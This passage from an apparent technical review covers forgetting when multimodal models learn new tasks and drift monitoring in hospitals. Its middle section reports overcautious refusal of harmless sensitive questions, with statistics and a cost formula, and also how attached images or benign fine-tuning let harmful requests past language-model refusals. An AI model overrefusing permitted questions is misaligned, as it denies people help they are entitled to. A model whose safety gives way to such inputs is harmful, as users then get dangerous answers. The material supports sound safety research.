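Standard remedies barely reduce drift. On a dataset of audio-visual events, iCaRL, which retrains on stored examples, clearly improved accuracy but reduced drift only from 0.813 to 0.779. The researchers therefore added CMCDR, a penalty on changes in the contributions. With this penalty, iCaRL's drift halved to 0.389, its forgetting fell from 25.6 to 17.4 points and its average accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.9%. Across six benchmarks and several base methods, CMCDR reduced forgetting by between 0.85 and 11.55 points.

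The method has to run the model on all 2^M subsets of M modalities, and it can block a shift that would have helped the old task. The experiments added new classes or question types but kept the modalities the same, so they didn't measure the drift from adding a modality, which may well be larger.

### Penalties on change

One way to protect old abilities is to make important weights expensive to change. The standard method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), trains on

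L = L_new + (λ/2) · Σ_k F_k (θ_k − θ_k,old)²

where θ_k is a weight and F_k is the average squared gradient of the old loss with respect to that weight. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.1 costs 0.5 if F_k is 100, and 0.005 if F_k is 1. The developer must store the old value and the importance of every trainable weight. No old data is necessary during the new training, provided the developer calculated the importances before deleting it.

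F_k describes the old loss only near the old weights, and it treats each weight separately although weights act together. These limits may be why EWC's results vary so much. With the smallest Qwen model, Yang and colleagues found that EWC cut forgetting from 19.8% to 8.5% on commonsense questions but raised it from 9.3% to 17.2% on science questions.

Penalising changes in the output may work better. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) describes a model whose text ability collapsed as it learned an image style. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 13.71 to 229.8. When training penalised departures from the original model's predictions on ordinary text, perplexity ended at 13.53 and the model learned the style just as well.

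This penalty protects only the abilities the reference model had. In a related experiment, a model that had learned Welsh through an add-on lost it during image training. Tying the model to the original could not restore its Welsh, because the original had never learned the language. A developer who updates a product several times should therefore use the currently deployed version as the reference.

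### Replay and the problem of old patient data

Replay mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the new training, so the loss becomes L = L_new + β·L_stored. Every update then includes a gradient from the earlier tasks. Replay adds little computation. In experiments by Zhang, Qi and colleagues, replaying 10% of the old data raised the total from 53 to 59 GPU hours.

A small set of stored examples may not represent the old data well. Guo, Wang and colleagues found that storing 250 examples cut forgetting on their first dataset from 6.2 to 3.4 points, and storing 500 cut it to 1.1. *Merge then Realign* mainly measures performance on old modalities as a percentage of what models trained on each modality alone achieve. When the language model learned images first, replaying 10% of the data raised this score from 60% to 78%. When it learned the modalities in the reverse order, starting with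 3D point clouds, replaying 10% raised the score only from 49% to 52%, and replaying 1% lowered it to 44%.

*ConSurv* (Yu, Xiong et al., 2025) tested replay on a model that predicts cancer survival from microscope images of tissue and data on gene activity. The model learned four cancers in turn: bladder (373 patients), uterus (480), lung (453) and breast (955). The modalities stayed the same throughout, so this is evidence about forgetting in medical multimodal models, not about adding a modality. The score is similar to AUROC and measures how well the model ranks patients by how long they survive. With ordinary training, the score for bladder cancer fell from 0.607 to 0.500 after the model learned uterine cancer, and was 0.531 after it had learned all four.

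ConSurv stores feature vectors computed from 32 tissue slides. It penalises changes in how the model represents these cases, trains on their known outcomes, and processes each cancer type with its own selection of small subnetworks. Its average score over the four cancers was 0.601, compared with 0.572 for ordinary training and 0.611 for training on all the data at once. Forgetting hardly changed on this measure (0.088 against 0.094), and the scores varied by about 0.045 between repetitions. Forgetting dropped more clearly, from 0.136 to 0.049, on a version of the measure that adjusts for patients whose deaths the study did not observe. EWC and plain replay both averaged slightly below ordinary training.

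Replay requires old records that include every modality and the outcome, and the right to keep using them. Storing feature vectors instead of tissue slides saves space, but the vectors are still data about the patient, which Yu and colleagues list as a privacy concern.

If a manufacturer may not keep any of the old data, it can keep the old model instead. A method called Learning without Forgetting runs a frozen copy of the old model on the new data and trains the new model to give similar outputs for the old tasks. In the cancer study, this method averaged 0.591 with no stored patients, close to ConSurv's 0.601. But on the activity data used by Zhang, Chu and colleagues, it averaged 17% accuracy, compared with 72% for iCaRL with 320 stored examples. One likely reason for the difference is that the cancer model was always given the cancer type and had a separate output layer for each, while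 the activity model had to choose among all the activities it had learned so far.

A manufacturer that deletes its old patient records can still train the model, but it no longer has the old test set it needs to measure a(i, j). It would need permission to keep at least a test sample, or an agreement that the hospital holding the records will run the test.

### Merging weights, then briefly retraining

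When a language model learns a new modality, the model changes but the encoders for older modalities often stay frozen, so their output no longer suits it. Zhang, Qi and colleagues treat this mismatch and forgetting inside the language model as two separate causes of decline, and their method has one step for each.

The developer first trains on modality number i in the ordinary way, then averages the language model's weights with those of the previous version:

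θ_merged = ((i − 1)/i) · θ_previous + (1/i) · θ_trained

The two versions get equal weight for the second modality, but the previous version gets three-quarters of the weight for the fourth. The developer then freezes the language model and all encoders and retrains only the connectors between them, using 1% or 10% of the data from every modality so far.

Merging combined with retraining the connectors, using 10% of the data, kept 101% of the separately trained models' performance on old modalities when training started with images, and 93% in the reverse order. This took 61 GPU hours, compared with 53 for ordinary training. Merging alone kept 90% and 70%. Retraining the connectors alone kept 88% and 72%, compared with 60% and 49% with no protection, so much of the apparent forgetting was a mismatch that retraining the connectors could repair.

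After all four modalities were added, the average over both orders was 99.84%, which the researchers call nearly lossless. Their raw scores are less even: in the reverse order, point clouds ended at about 78% of the separate model's level, offset in the average by video at 115%. The merged model can also do worse on the modality just added. When point clouds came last, it reached about 85% of the separate model's level on them, while EWC reached 97%. All eight tests involved images, video, audio or point clouds, so the results don't show what happened to the model's text-only abilities.

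Averaging the weights of two versions of a model can also produce a model that is worse than both. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss is (w² − 1)². The loss is 0 at both w = 1 and w = −1, but 1 at their average, w = 0. Averaging works only if the loss stays low between the two versions, which is more likely when one version was made by briefly training the other.

### Separate parameters and frozen models

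Giving each modality its own weights prevents training on one from changing the weights of another, but it makes the model larger and often slower. PathWeave, which adds small modules for each modality, kept 87% and 80% of old performance in the same experiments, but it took 111 milliseconds per token (a word or part of one), compared with 34 for the other methods. Reserving part of a fixed-size network for each modality avoids this growth, but *MILE* (2026) reports that two such methods ran out of capacity for the later modalities when a model learned colour, infrared and grey images in turn.

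Separation also prevents useful sharing. In the cancer study, a version with separate add-on weights for each cancer forgot nothing but averaged 0.584, below ConSurv's 0.601, which suggests that what a model learns from one cancer can help with others.

Freezing the whole old model and training only new parts is the most complete form of separation. It prevents forgetting on old inputs, and can do so with little loss of performance on new ones. *Omni-Embed-Mini* (2026) compares frozen and trainable versions of models that turn several kinds of data into vectors for search. In a model with 0.9 billion parameters, training the old part as well improved every other modality by 1.1 to 5.7 points but lowered text by 3.1 points. At 2.3 billion parameters, doing so made every modality worse, including speech by 10.5 points.

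But freezing a model's weights does not guarantee its old behavior on inputs that mix old and new kinds of data, as new inputs often do. *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* (2026) describes a strict form of freezing, with extra modules that switch on only when the input contains audio or a thermal image. For any other input, the model's output is exactly what it was before, which the developers confirmed with equality tests. When the input includes a recording, however, the modules also process the accompanying text, and there is no earlier output for that combination to compare with. Inputs containing both audio and a thermal image, which would switch on both sets of modules, have not been tested.

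A model can read each part of a mixed input correctly and still give a wrong answer when it has to use them together. The models in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) could copy out text from an image almost perfectly, but when information conflicted, they used that text differently from the same words typed in. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) reports that adding an unrelated passage to a question about an image generally made answers worse and pushed them towards "no". These studies did not isolate the effect of freezing.

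An alarm with a frozen vital-signs model has the same weakness. If a patient has reassuring vital signs but an X-ray that shows fluid in the lungs, the new part of the system determines how much each one counts. Because the old model is frozen, the manufacturer doesn't have to check it for damage, but it still has to test the alarm on patients whose vital signs and X-rays conflict.

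## How adding images or sound weakens a language model's safety training

A chatbot that gains image input faces both problems from the last section. Training on images can change how it answers plain text. Even if developers freeze all the original weights, the chatbot receives combinations of text and images that its safety training never included. Many language models that refuse a harmful request in text will answer it after developers attach an image encoder, sometimes even when the image is blank. Several newer models instead refuse more requests when an image is present, including harmless ones.

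### Harmful answers before and after

The usual measure is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, as judged by another model. It is called the attack success rate in papers and the harmful-answer rate in this section.

In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured how often LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, a language model with extensive safety training, gave harmful answers before and after they trained it to accept images. They used automatic filters to remove unsafe text and pictures from the training data, then trained the model on captions and questions about images, which updated the language model's own weights. On text-only requests, the harmful-answer rate rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. On three test sets with images, the rate after training was 96.2%. The model did about as well as before on general language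 tests, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the change.

The text and image tests used different requests, so the gap between 54.4% and 96.2% doesn't isolate the effect of the image. *VLM-GUARD* (2025) describes a cleaner comparison, in which LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that accepts images, received the same 100 harmful instructions with and without a blank picture. The harmful-answer rate was 15% without the picture and 34% with it. Pictures related to the request may do more damage. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) used 750 harmful prompts, each with a matching photograph from a web search. The text-only language model inside LLaVA gave unsafe answers to 26.1% of the prompts, and LLaVA with the photographs gave them to 68.3%.

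*The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the blank-image test on a wider set of models. The table combines its figures for Pixtral, Claude, GPT and Gemini with the results for LLaMA-2 and LLaVA.

| Model | What changed | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 Chat 7B | Image training, tested on text | 10.4% | 54.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Blank image attached | 15% | 34% |
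| Pixtral 12B | Blank image attached | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Blank image attached | 18% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Blank image attached | 11% | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini | Blank image attached | 6% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Blank image attached | 14% | 13% |

The studies used different requests and judges, so only the change within each row is meaningful. The drops for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash could be due to chance. The drop for Claude is clear, because the blank image prevented 18 harmful answers out of 100 and caused none.

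Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model tested by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, also became more cautious with a blank image, so the problem does not simply divide open models from commercial ones. Two other open models hardly changed. In three generations of one open model family, the blank image raised refusals of harmless but sensitive questions by 8, 1 and 28 points, from oldest to newest. The direction of the effect probably depends on how each model was trained, but nobody outside the companies can say which part of the training is responsible.

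### How an image can move a request past a refusal

Each layer of a language model passes on a hidden state, a vector of numbers that represents the input so far. The modality gap is the separation between the hidden states for different modalities, such as images and text. Yang, Stice and colleagues found that image vectors in the LLaVA model were more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors were from each other.

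According to *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024), refusals fail because adding an image shifts the hidden states away from the region where the language model learned to refuse.

A simplified model shows what such a shift can do. Suppose that *h* is the hidden state for a request, *r* is the direction that distinguishes requests the model refuses, and the model refuses when the score r · h is above 1. An attached image adds a shift *d*, so the score becomes

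r · (h + d) = r · h + r · d

Suppose a harmful request scores 1.6, a harmless question about a sensitive subject scores 0.7, and a request for a recipe scores −2. If an image lowers each score by 0.9, the harmful request falls to 0.7 and the model answers it. If an image instead raises each score by 0.5, the sensitive question rises to 1.2 and the model refuses it, but it still answers the recipe request, now at −1.5. The same mechanism could produce both LLaVA's harmful answers and the extra refusals in other models, but this is unconfirmed because outsiders can't inspect the hidden states of hosted models.

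Some direct evidence from open models supports the gap explanation. *VLM-GUARD* plotted LLaVA's hidden states and found that harmful and harmless requests formed fairly distinct groups, which blurred when a blank image was attached. Yang, Stice and colleagues compared a handful of models and found a correlation of 0.71 between the size of the gap and the share of unsafe answers. With so few models, chance or some other difference between them could easily produce that figure. Their stronger evidence is that when they made the gap smaller during training, the models gave fewer unsafe answers, although the improvement was uneven.

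### How image training erodes refusals in plain text

LLaMA-2 gave many more harmful answers to text-only requests because training had changed the language model itself. The modality gap can't explain the increase, since those inputs contained no image. This is a form of catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen without harmful data, because ordinary training on image questions rewards a model for answering and rarely includes requests it should refuse.

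LLaMA-2 also became more willing to answer the questions in XSTest, which are safe but sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). The original model refused 68% of them, and the version with images refused 19.6%. Some of the lost caution was therefore excessive, but not all of it, because the version with images also produced five times as many harmful answers.

Lee, Kim and colleagues looked for the damage in layers 6 to 14, which earlier work had linked to recognising and refusing harmful requests. After image training, the hidden states in these layers had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to those of the original model on the same harmful questions. Later layers changed even more, so this comparison alone doesn't show that layers 6 to 14 matter most. But freezing them during image training preserved more of the model's safety than freezing other layers did.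 This helped mostly on text requests, with modest gains on requests with images.

That result suggests that erosion and the modality gap are separate problems. If erosion were the only cause, protecting the old refusals should have helped about equally with text and images.

### Harm from a harmless picture and a harmless question

Some requests are dangerous only when their parts are combined, a problem called compositional harm. For example, someone who is very cold asks for the warmest place to put their hands and attaches a photograph of an open fire. An answer that recommends the fire could cause serious burns, but a filter that checks the text and the image separately would pass both because neither is objectionable on its own.

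Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, tested two open models on SIUO, a benchmark of 167 such cases. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a safe answer to 26.3% of them and LLaVA-1.5-7B to 13.2%. Neither the modality gap nor erosion fully explains these low rates, because even a model that handled images exactly like text and had kept all its refusals would have to infer an unstated danger.

These failures may happen because the risky part of the image has little influence in the layers of the model linked to refusal. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) examines attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step. In failed cases with harmless text and a risky image, the parts that showed the risk received 2.98% of the attention given to the image in those layers. This low share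 does not by itself prove that the model gave them too little weight, because a risky object may take up only a small part of the image.

Models can learn to avoid compositional harm from a fairly small set of examples. Lee, Shu and Xiong took 700 ordinary photographs and generated two questions for each, one harmless and one that became dangerous in combination with the picture. Training on these 1,400 examples raised the share of safe answers from 26.3% to 69.5% for Qwen and from 13.2% to 73.7% for LLaVA. Pragma-VL, a reinforcement-learning method with about 123,000 annotated examples, reached 61.1% on Qwen. Training on the smaller dataset also made Qwen refuse fewer harmless requests (7% against 42%). However, that dataset was designed for this kind of harm, while Pragma-VL had broader aims.

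The same study gives a reason to be cautious about such scores, which measure how a model behaves on the test cases but not how easily that behaviour can be lost. The researchers found signals in Qwen's hidden states that distinguished dangerous combinations from harmless ones, some almost perfectly. Removing the signals that were best at this reduced the model's safe answers by less than removing random ones. Recognising a danger and refusing to help with it therefore seem to depend on partly different internal processes. The researchers also showed that someone with access to the model's internals can undo most of its new caution without any retraining.

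### What the Gemma study can show

Gemma3-4B is a small Google model that accepts text and images. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained it on 1,500 examples, each a picture of a face with a question and a racist answer. They then tested it on unrelated material, using 150 text prompts and 250 general questions about photographs. A judge model rated how severely misaligned each answer was on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question. The average score on the image questions rose from 1.37 before training to 70.71 after it. On the text prompts, the average after training was 41.19.

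The study used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices. With the smallest matrices tested, the score was 39.12 on image questions but only 1.19 on text. If a developer had run only the text test, the model would have appeared undamaged.

This is useful evidence that text tests can miss damage, but weak evidence about what happens when a developer adds a modality with harmless data. Gemma already accepted images, the training answers were harmful, and the main comparison has no version trained only on harmless examples. When Gulati and Raval replaced 90% of the harmful data with harmless data, the model still scored 39.12. A small amount of harmful data can therefore do a lot of damage, but the harmless data may have contributed none of it. The difference between image and text scores is also hard to interpret because the questions differed and all the training examples contained images.

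The filtered-data experiment with LLaMA-2 is much better evidence on harmless additions. The Gemma study is a warning about data quality, because a few biased or abusive examples in a large collection of captions could affect answers on unrelated subjects.

### Sound and video

Safety training seems to hold up better when requests are spoken than when they include images. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave leading speech models the same requests as text and as speech, and the models refused harmful ones about as often in either form. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) also found only small differences. Phi4 gave more toxic answers to audio than to text, while Qwen2 did the opposite.

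The reason may be that a model can turn speech into something close to text. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, looked for the parts of five speech models that refusals of spoken requests depend on. In Qwen2.5-Omni, they measured how strongly the first word of an answer leaned towards refusal, on a scale where harmful requests averaged 6.85. Removing one pattern of activity from a middle layer of the language model lowered this score by 7.10, while removing the corresponding pattern where audio enters the model lowered it by only 0.013. A pattern they found using text alone had almost the same effect on spoken requests, which suggests that the speech model reuses the refusals its language model learned from text.

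The effect shrank from 7.10 to 1.79 when the harmless requests used for comparison were worded more naturally. The recordings were also word-for-word readings of written prompts, which is the easiest case for reusing refusal behavior learned from text. Inheriting a mechanism doesn't guarantee that it works well. The five models refused between 60% and 100% of harmful spoken requests, and a sixth refused almost none.

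A larger weakness appears when the words are harmless and only the sound signals a risk. In one *VoxSafeBench* case, a child asks how to replace a ceiling light bulb. The model should give an adult instructions but tell a child to get an adult's help. Leading models could usually tell that the speaker was a child when asked directly, and they responded properly when the text stated it. But when the voice was the only clue, they often gave the ordinary answer, even though the researchers had told them that the speaker's voice and surroundings might matter. As with compositional harm in images, the model has the relevant information but does not act on it.

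Later training on harmless audio can also weaken refusals. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) trained three speech models on random samples of ordinary spoken questions. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to between 0.2% and 7.7% of harmful spoken requests. Afterwards, they did so for between 2.9% and 32.7%, and the rate rose in eight of the nine runs. The study also reports a rate of 87%, but that is a worst case from a deliberately selected training set.

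The audio encoders were frozen, so the change must have come from elsewhere in the models. Roh and colleagues report that the models still recognised harmful requests but that the signal for refusal in the late layers had weakened. Their estimate of that signal for Qwen2.5-Omni is fragile because it relies on a comparison with a single request that the original model had answered. The effect of the training format also differed between models. Training Audio Flamingo 3 on one set of questions as audio raised its harmful-answer rate from 7.7% to 20.2%, while training it on transcripts of the same questions lowered the rate to 2.1%. For Qwen2.5-Omni, training on the transcripts did more damage than training on the audio.

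There is less evidence on video and on models that take every modality. Qwen2.5-Omni accepts images and video as well as speech, but both of these studies tested its refusals only on speech. Wang, Liu and colleagues list VA-SafetyBench, Omni-SafetyBench and OutSafe-Bench as safety benchmarks that include video, but say that none of them contains cases where the words and the sound call for different responses. It is reasonable to expect failures like those with images, but the image results vary too much between models to show how large the problem would be.

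### Adding safety examples

The most direct fix is to train the model on harmful requests in the new modality, paired with suitable refusals. The table shows results from Lee, Kim and colleagues, who tried this on LLaMA-2 Chat and on Tulu-2, a model of the same design with less safety training. Lower is better in every column, including the last, which is the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model refused.

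| Model and safety training | Harmful answers, text | Harmful answers, images | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, before images | 10.4% | – | 68.0% |
| LLaMA-2 with images, no repair | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% |
| Safety examples mixed into image training | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% |
| Safety examples after image training | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% |
| Tulu-2 with images, no repair | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% |
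| Tulu-2 with text-only safety preferences | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% |
| Tulu-2 with image safety preferences | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% |

Safety training on text alone lowered Tulu-2's harmful-answer rate on images only from 95.4% to 90.8%. Mixing image examples into LLaMA-2's training nearly solved the problem for images but left most of it in place for text. Despite the 3.1% figure, the rate on SIUO, the compositional benchmark, was still 39.5%, so examples of obvious harm did not teach the model to recognise less obvious harm.

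Adding the safety examples afterwards worked best against harmful requests but interfered most with harmless use. The model refused 73.2% of the harmless questions, somewhat more than the original LLaMA-2 had. Its average accuracy on three tests of image understanding fell from 64.3% to 42.3%. Nearly all of that fall came from one test, where its score dropped from 61.2 to about 2, while its scores on the other two fell by 3 to 5 points. This may reflect a change in how the model responds to that one test's questions more than a general loss of vision.

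Averaging weights gave a better compromise. The researchers averaged two models, with 40% from the safety-trained model and 60% from a version trained further on image conversations. The result was about as safe as the safety-trained model and kept most of the image-trained version's ability with images. But they chose the proportions by comparing scores on the same kinds of tests, so the balance might be less favourable on new ones.

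### Steering the model as it answers

VLM-Guard leaves the weights alone and changes the hidden states while the model is producing an answer. Its developers first ran pairs of harmful and harmless questions through the language model as text. From the differences between the hidden states, they calculated a direction *v* that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. When a user sends a request with an image, the method checks whether the hidden state points towards the harmful side, and if so it strengthens that component. With a single direction of length 1, the final step is

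h_new = h + α · (h · v) · v, if h · v > 0

where α sets the strength. If h · v is 2 and α is 0.5, the harmful component grows from 2 to 3, which makes a refusal more likely. If h · v is zero or negative, this step does nothing.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the method cut the harmful-answer rate from 34% to 6% for requests with a blank image, and from 72% to 6% on a benchmark where the harmful request depends on both text and image. Simply telling the model to put safety first lowered the rates to 24% and 13%. *VLM-GUARD* checked that the answers remained fluent, but refusals can be fluent too, so this check does not show whether the model started refusing harmless questions.

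Any method that steers a model toward refusal risks making it refuse safe requests too. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) points out one reason, which is that image inputs may lie partly along the refusal direction whatever they show. *SARSteer* (2025), which adapts steering to audio, addresses the risk by pairing each harmful spoken question with a safe one in nearly the same words. These pairs make it much harder for a method to score well by refusing everything.

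An ordinary written instruction to refuse harmful requests brought the fine-tuned speech models' harmful answers close to zero on one of two benchmarks and reduced them on the other. This supports the view that the models had not lost the ability to refuse. Such an instruction is also easy to try, although one that works on a fixed list of requests may fail when users try to get around it.

### Closing the gap in pretraining

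Yang, Stice and colleagues acted earlier, during the first training of the connector between the image encoder and the language model. Their method, ReGap, adds a penalty on the distance between image and text vectors:

L = L_caption + α · (1/mn) · Σ_a Σ_b ‖v_a − t_b‖²

L_caption is the ordinary loss for predicting captions, v_a is one of the m image vectors, t_b is one of the n text vectors, and α keeps the penalty from overwhelming the rest of the training. This training requires no safety examples.

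On the prompts with matching photographs, ReGap lowered LLaVA's rate of unsafe answers from 68.3% to 52.0%. Across seven tests, the average rate fell only from 50.4% to 44.8%, compared with 12.4% for the text-only language model. On FigStep, which puts the harmful request in the image as text, the rate barely changed, from 59.0% to 58.8%. Narrowing the gap evidently doesn't make LLaVA treat a request written in an image like a typed one.

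ReGap did better on MiniGPT-4, where the average fell from 54.4% to 30.1%. Combining it with image encoders built to resist manipulated pictures also helped, bringing LLaVA's average down to 33.5%. LLaVA's average score on general image tests fell only slightly, from 49.6 to 48.5. However, developers can't simply add ReGap to a model they have already released with image input. When the researchers applied the penalty during later fine-tuning instead, the model gave barely fewer unsafe answers on the photograph test, and with a stronger penalty it could stop producing useful output.

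### Refusing harmless questions about images

The blank image that made Claude Sonnet 4.6 safer also made it refuse many more harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested harmless questions that touch on privacy, self-harm, violence and similar subjects. Attaching the blank image raised Claude's refusal rate on these questions from 12% to 63%, GPT-4o mini's from 12% to 46%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 11% to 34%. Claude and GPT-4o mini refused no more neutral requests than before, so a test on everyday questions would have missed the problem.

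The models also reacted to details that don't indicate whether a user is more likely to ask for something harmful. This weakens the defense that the extra refusals are sensible caution because people who attach images may make harmful requests more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 22 percentage points more often with a black square than with a white one. Telling the models to ignore the picture undid only a small part of the effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly reacted to a blank image, but its refusal rate rose from 14% to 40% when an instruction mentioned an attached file that wasn't there.

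Whether the extra caution is worth its price depends on how common harmful requests are. If a fraction π of requests is harmful, the blank image does more good than harm only if one harmful answer is worse than k wrongful refusals, where

k = ((1 − π)/π) · (rise in wrongful refusals / fall in harmful answers)

For Claude, the second factor is 51/18, or about 2.8. If one in 100 requests on sensitive subjects is harmful, k is 99 × 2.8, or about 280. That could be a fair trade for some harms, such as help with a weapon. It probably isn't for most questions about privacy or self-harm, where a wrongful refusal may itself leave someone without help.

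Instructions to be careful can also cause unnecessary refusals. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) told three models to decline whenever an answer was uncertain or not clearly visible in the image. Qwen3-VL-8B, which had declined none of the questions before, then declined 28% to 56% of them, depending on the test set. LLaVA-1.6 declined 3% to 13%. The instruction was about uncertainty, not harm, but it often led the model to decline questions it had been able to answer without the instruction.

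To check whether the models had stopped using the picture, the researchers replaced it with a corrupted version and measured how much the score of the first word of the response changed. The picture still influenced that score when the models declined to answer, though this does not necessarily mean they had the right answer available. A further experiment gives stronger evidence that they did. When the researchers suppressed the activity linked to refusal, the models went back to answering from the picture.

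A refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the requests were. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) distinguishes correctly declining to answer because a picture doesn't contain the answer from mistakenly refusing a harmless question because of a safety instruction. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests alone, so a developer who adds images also needs to test questions the model can't answer from the picture and harmless questions it should answer. The developer needs to test all three kinds with and without a picture.

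## Detecting input changes while the model is in use

The developer chooses the test inputs before release, but afterwards the inputs depend on which patients a hospital admits, which machines it buys and what users upload. Someone therefore has to keep checking that they still resemble the test data. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

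Monitoring the hospital alarm starts with choosing reference data, usually the validation records. The hospital reduces each input to a few numbers, compares recent numbers with the reference, and issues a warning if the difference is too large to be chance. Staff then look for the cause and decide whether to test the alarm again. Suppose new finger sensors read blood oxygen two points lower than the old ones. The comparison would reveal the drop, an engineer would trace it to the sensors, and the manufacturer would check how many deteriorating patients the alarm now catches.

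### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The simplest method tests each variable separately. Let F(z) be the share of patients whose reading is z or lower. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the old and new shares:

Z = max_z |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

If 20% of the reference patients and 35% of recent patients had a blood oxygen reading of 93 or lower, Z is at least 0.15. The test converts Z into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed. Testing more variables makes a false warning more likely, so the Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-warning rate α by the number of variables K. With 20 variables and α = 0.05, the hospital responds only if at least one p-value is below 0.0025.

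Testing each type of input separately can miss changes in how the inputs fit together. If a software fault attached X-rays to the wrong patients, the vital signs and the X-rays would each look normal as a group. Only a test that examines each patient's vital signs and X-ray together could detect the fault.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can do this. It relies on a similarity function, such as k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical records and close to 0 for very different ones:

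MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If similarity averages 0.6 within each group and 0.5 between them, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. To test whether this is unusually large, the hospital shuffles the records between the groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups give a value at least as high.

Another option is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones, using half of the records for training and half for testing. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, so its number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with probability 0.5. It would get at least 120 out of 200 right by chance about 0.3% of the time. Staff can also look for clues about what changed in the records that the classifier most confidently labels as new.

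*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared these methods on small images of digits and everyday objects, with simulated changes such as noise, rotation and missing classes. Images have too many pixels to compare easily, so the researchers tried several ways of summarising them. The best summary was the output of the monitored image classifier, with a separate test on each output. This detected 47% of the changes with 100 images and 79% with 10,000. The classifier trained to separate old images from new ones detected 21% and 67% with the same numbers of images.

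On medical images, the order was different. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) simulated changes in a set of 130,486 retinal photographs, and the old-versus-new classifier did best. With 500 images to train on and 500 to test, it always detected a shift towards one level of image quality or towards patients with other eye diseases. It needed 30,000 training images to detect a change in the proportion of men and women 79% of the time. This weakness matters less because the monitored diagnostic model found serious disease equally often in both sexes. The diagnostic model's detection rate did differ between ethnic groups, from 50% to 79%, but the classifier easily detected most shifts in ethnicity.

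The easiest change to detect was the arrival of images worse than any in the reference data. Detecting it took about 150 images. A new modality is an even more extreme change, and a simple check of the file type would reveal it. The changes that are hard to detect come later, when the X-rays still look like X-rays but come from a different mix of patients or machines.

### Estimating accuracy before the outcomes arrive

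A change in the inputs doesn't show whether the model has become worse, and the outcomes that would show it may take months. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimate the error rate from the model's own confidence. On reference cases with known outcomes, they choose a threshold t so that the share of cases below it equals the error rate. They then apply the same threshold to new cases:

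share_old(confidence < t) = error_old

estimated error_new = share_new(confidence < t)

Suppose that, among 1,000 reference patients, the alarm was wrong about 100 and its confidence was below 0.7 for 100. If its confidence is below 0.7 for 150 of the next 1,000 patients, the estimated error rate is 15%. On standard image and language datasets, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. But it assumes that the same threshold still fits the new data, so it would miss errors that a model makes with high confidence on images from a new machine. A manufacturer that has just added X-rays also can't set the threshold until it has outcomes for patients with X-rays.

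No method that uses only inputs can detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The chance that such a method issues a warning depends only on the distribution of the inputs. If that distribution stays the same while the relation changes, then

P(warning | relation changed) = P(warning | nothing changed) ≤ α

The new drug in the earlier example of concept shift would therefore trigger a warning no more often than would happen by chance. Adding the model's outputs to the comparison doesn't help, because the model calculates them from the inputs.

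Even when the inputs change, they may not show what the change means. Garg and colleagues proved that without assumptions about the model or the shift, no method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data works in every case. In a simplified, invented example, an alarm sounds whenever vital signs are abnormal, and the number of patients with abnormal vital signs rises from 200 to 300 in 1,000. This could be covariate shift, in which the risk for given vital signs stays the same, or label shift, in which more patients are deteriorating.

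| Per 1,000 patients | Old data | New data, covariate shift | New data, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal vital signs | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Deteriorate | 100 | 138 | 250 |
| Deteriorate without an alarm | 20 | 18 | 50 |
| False alarms | 120 | 180 | 100 |

The inputs are identical in the last two columns, but the alarm misses 18 patients in one case and 50 in the other. To find out which case applies, the hospital has to check what happened to at least some patients.

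### Limiting false warnings over time

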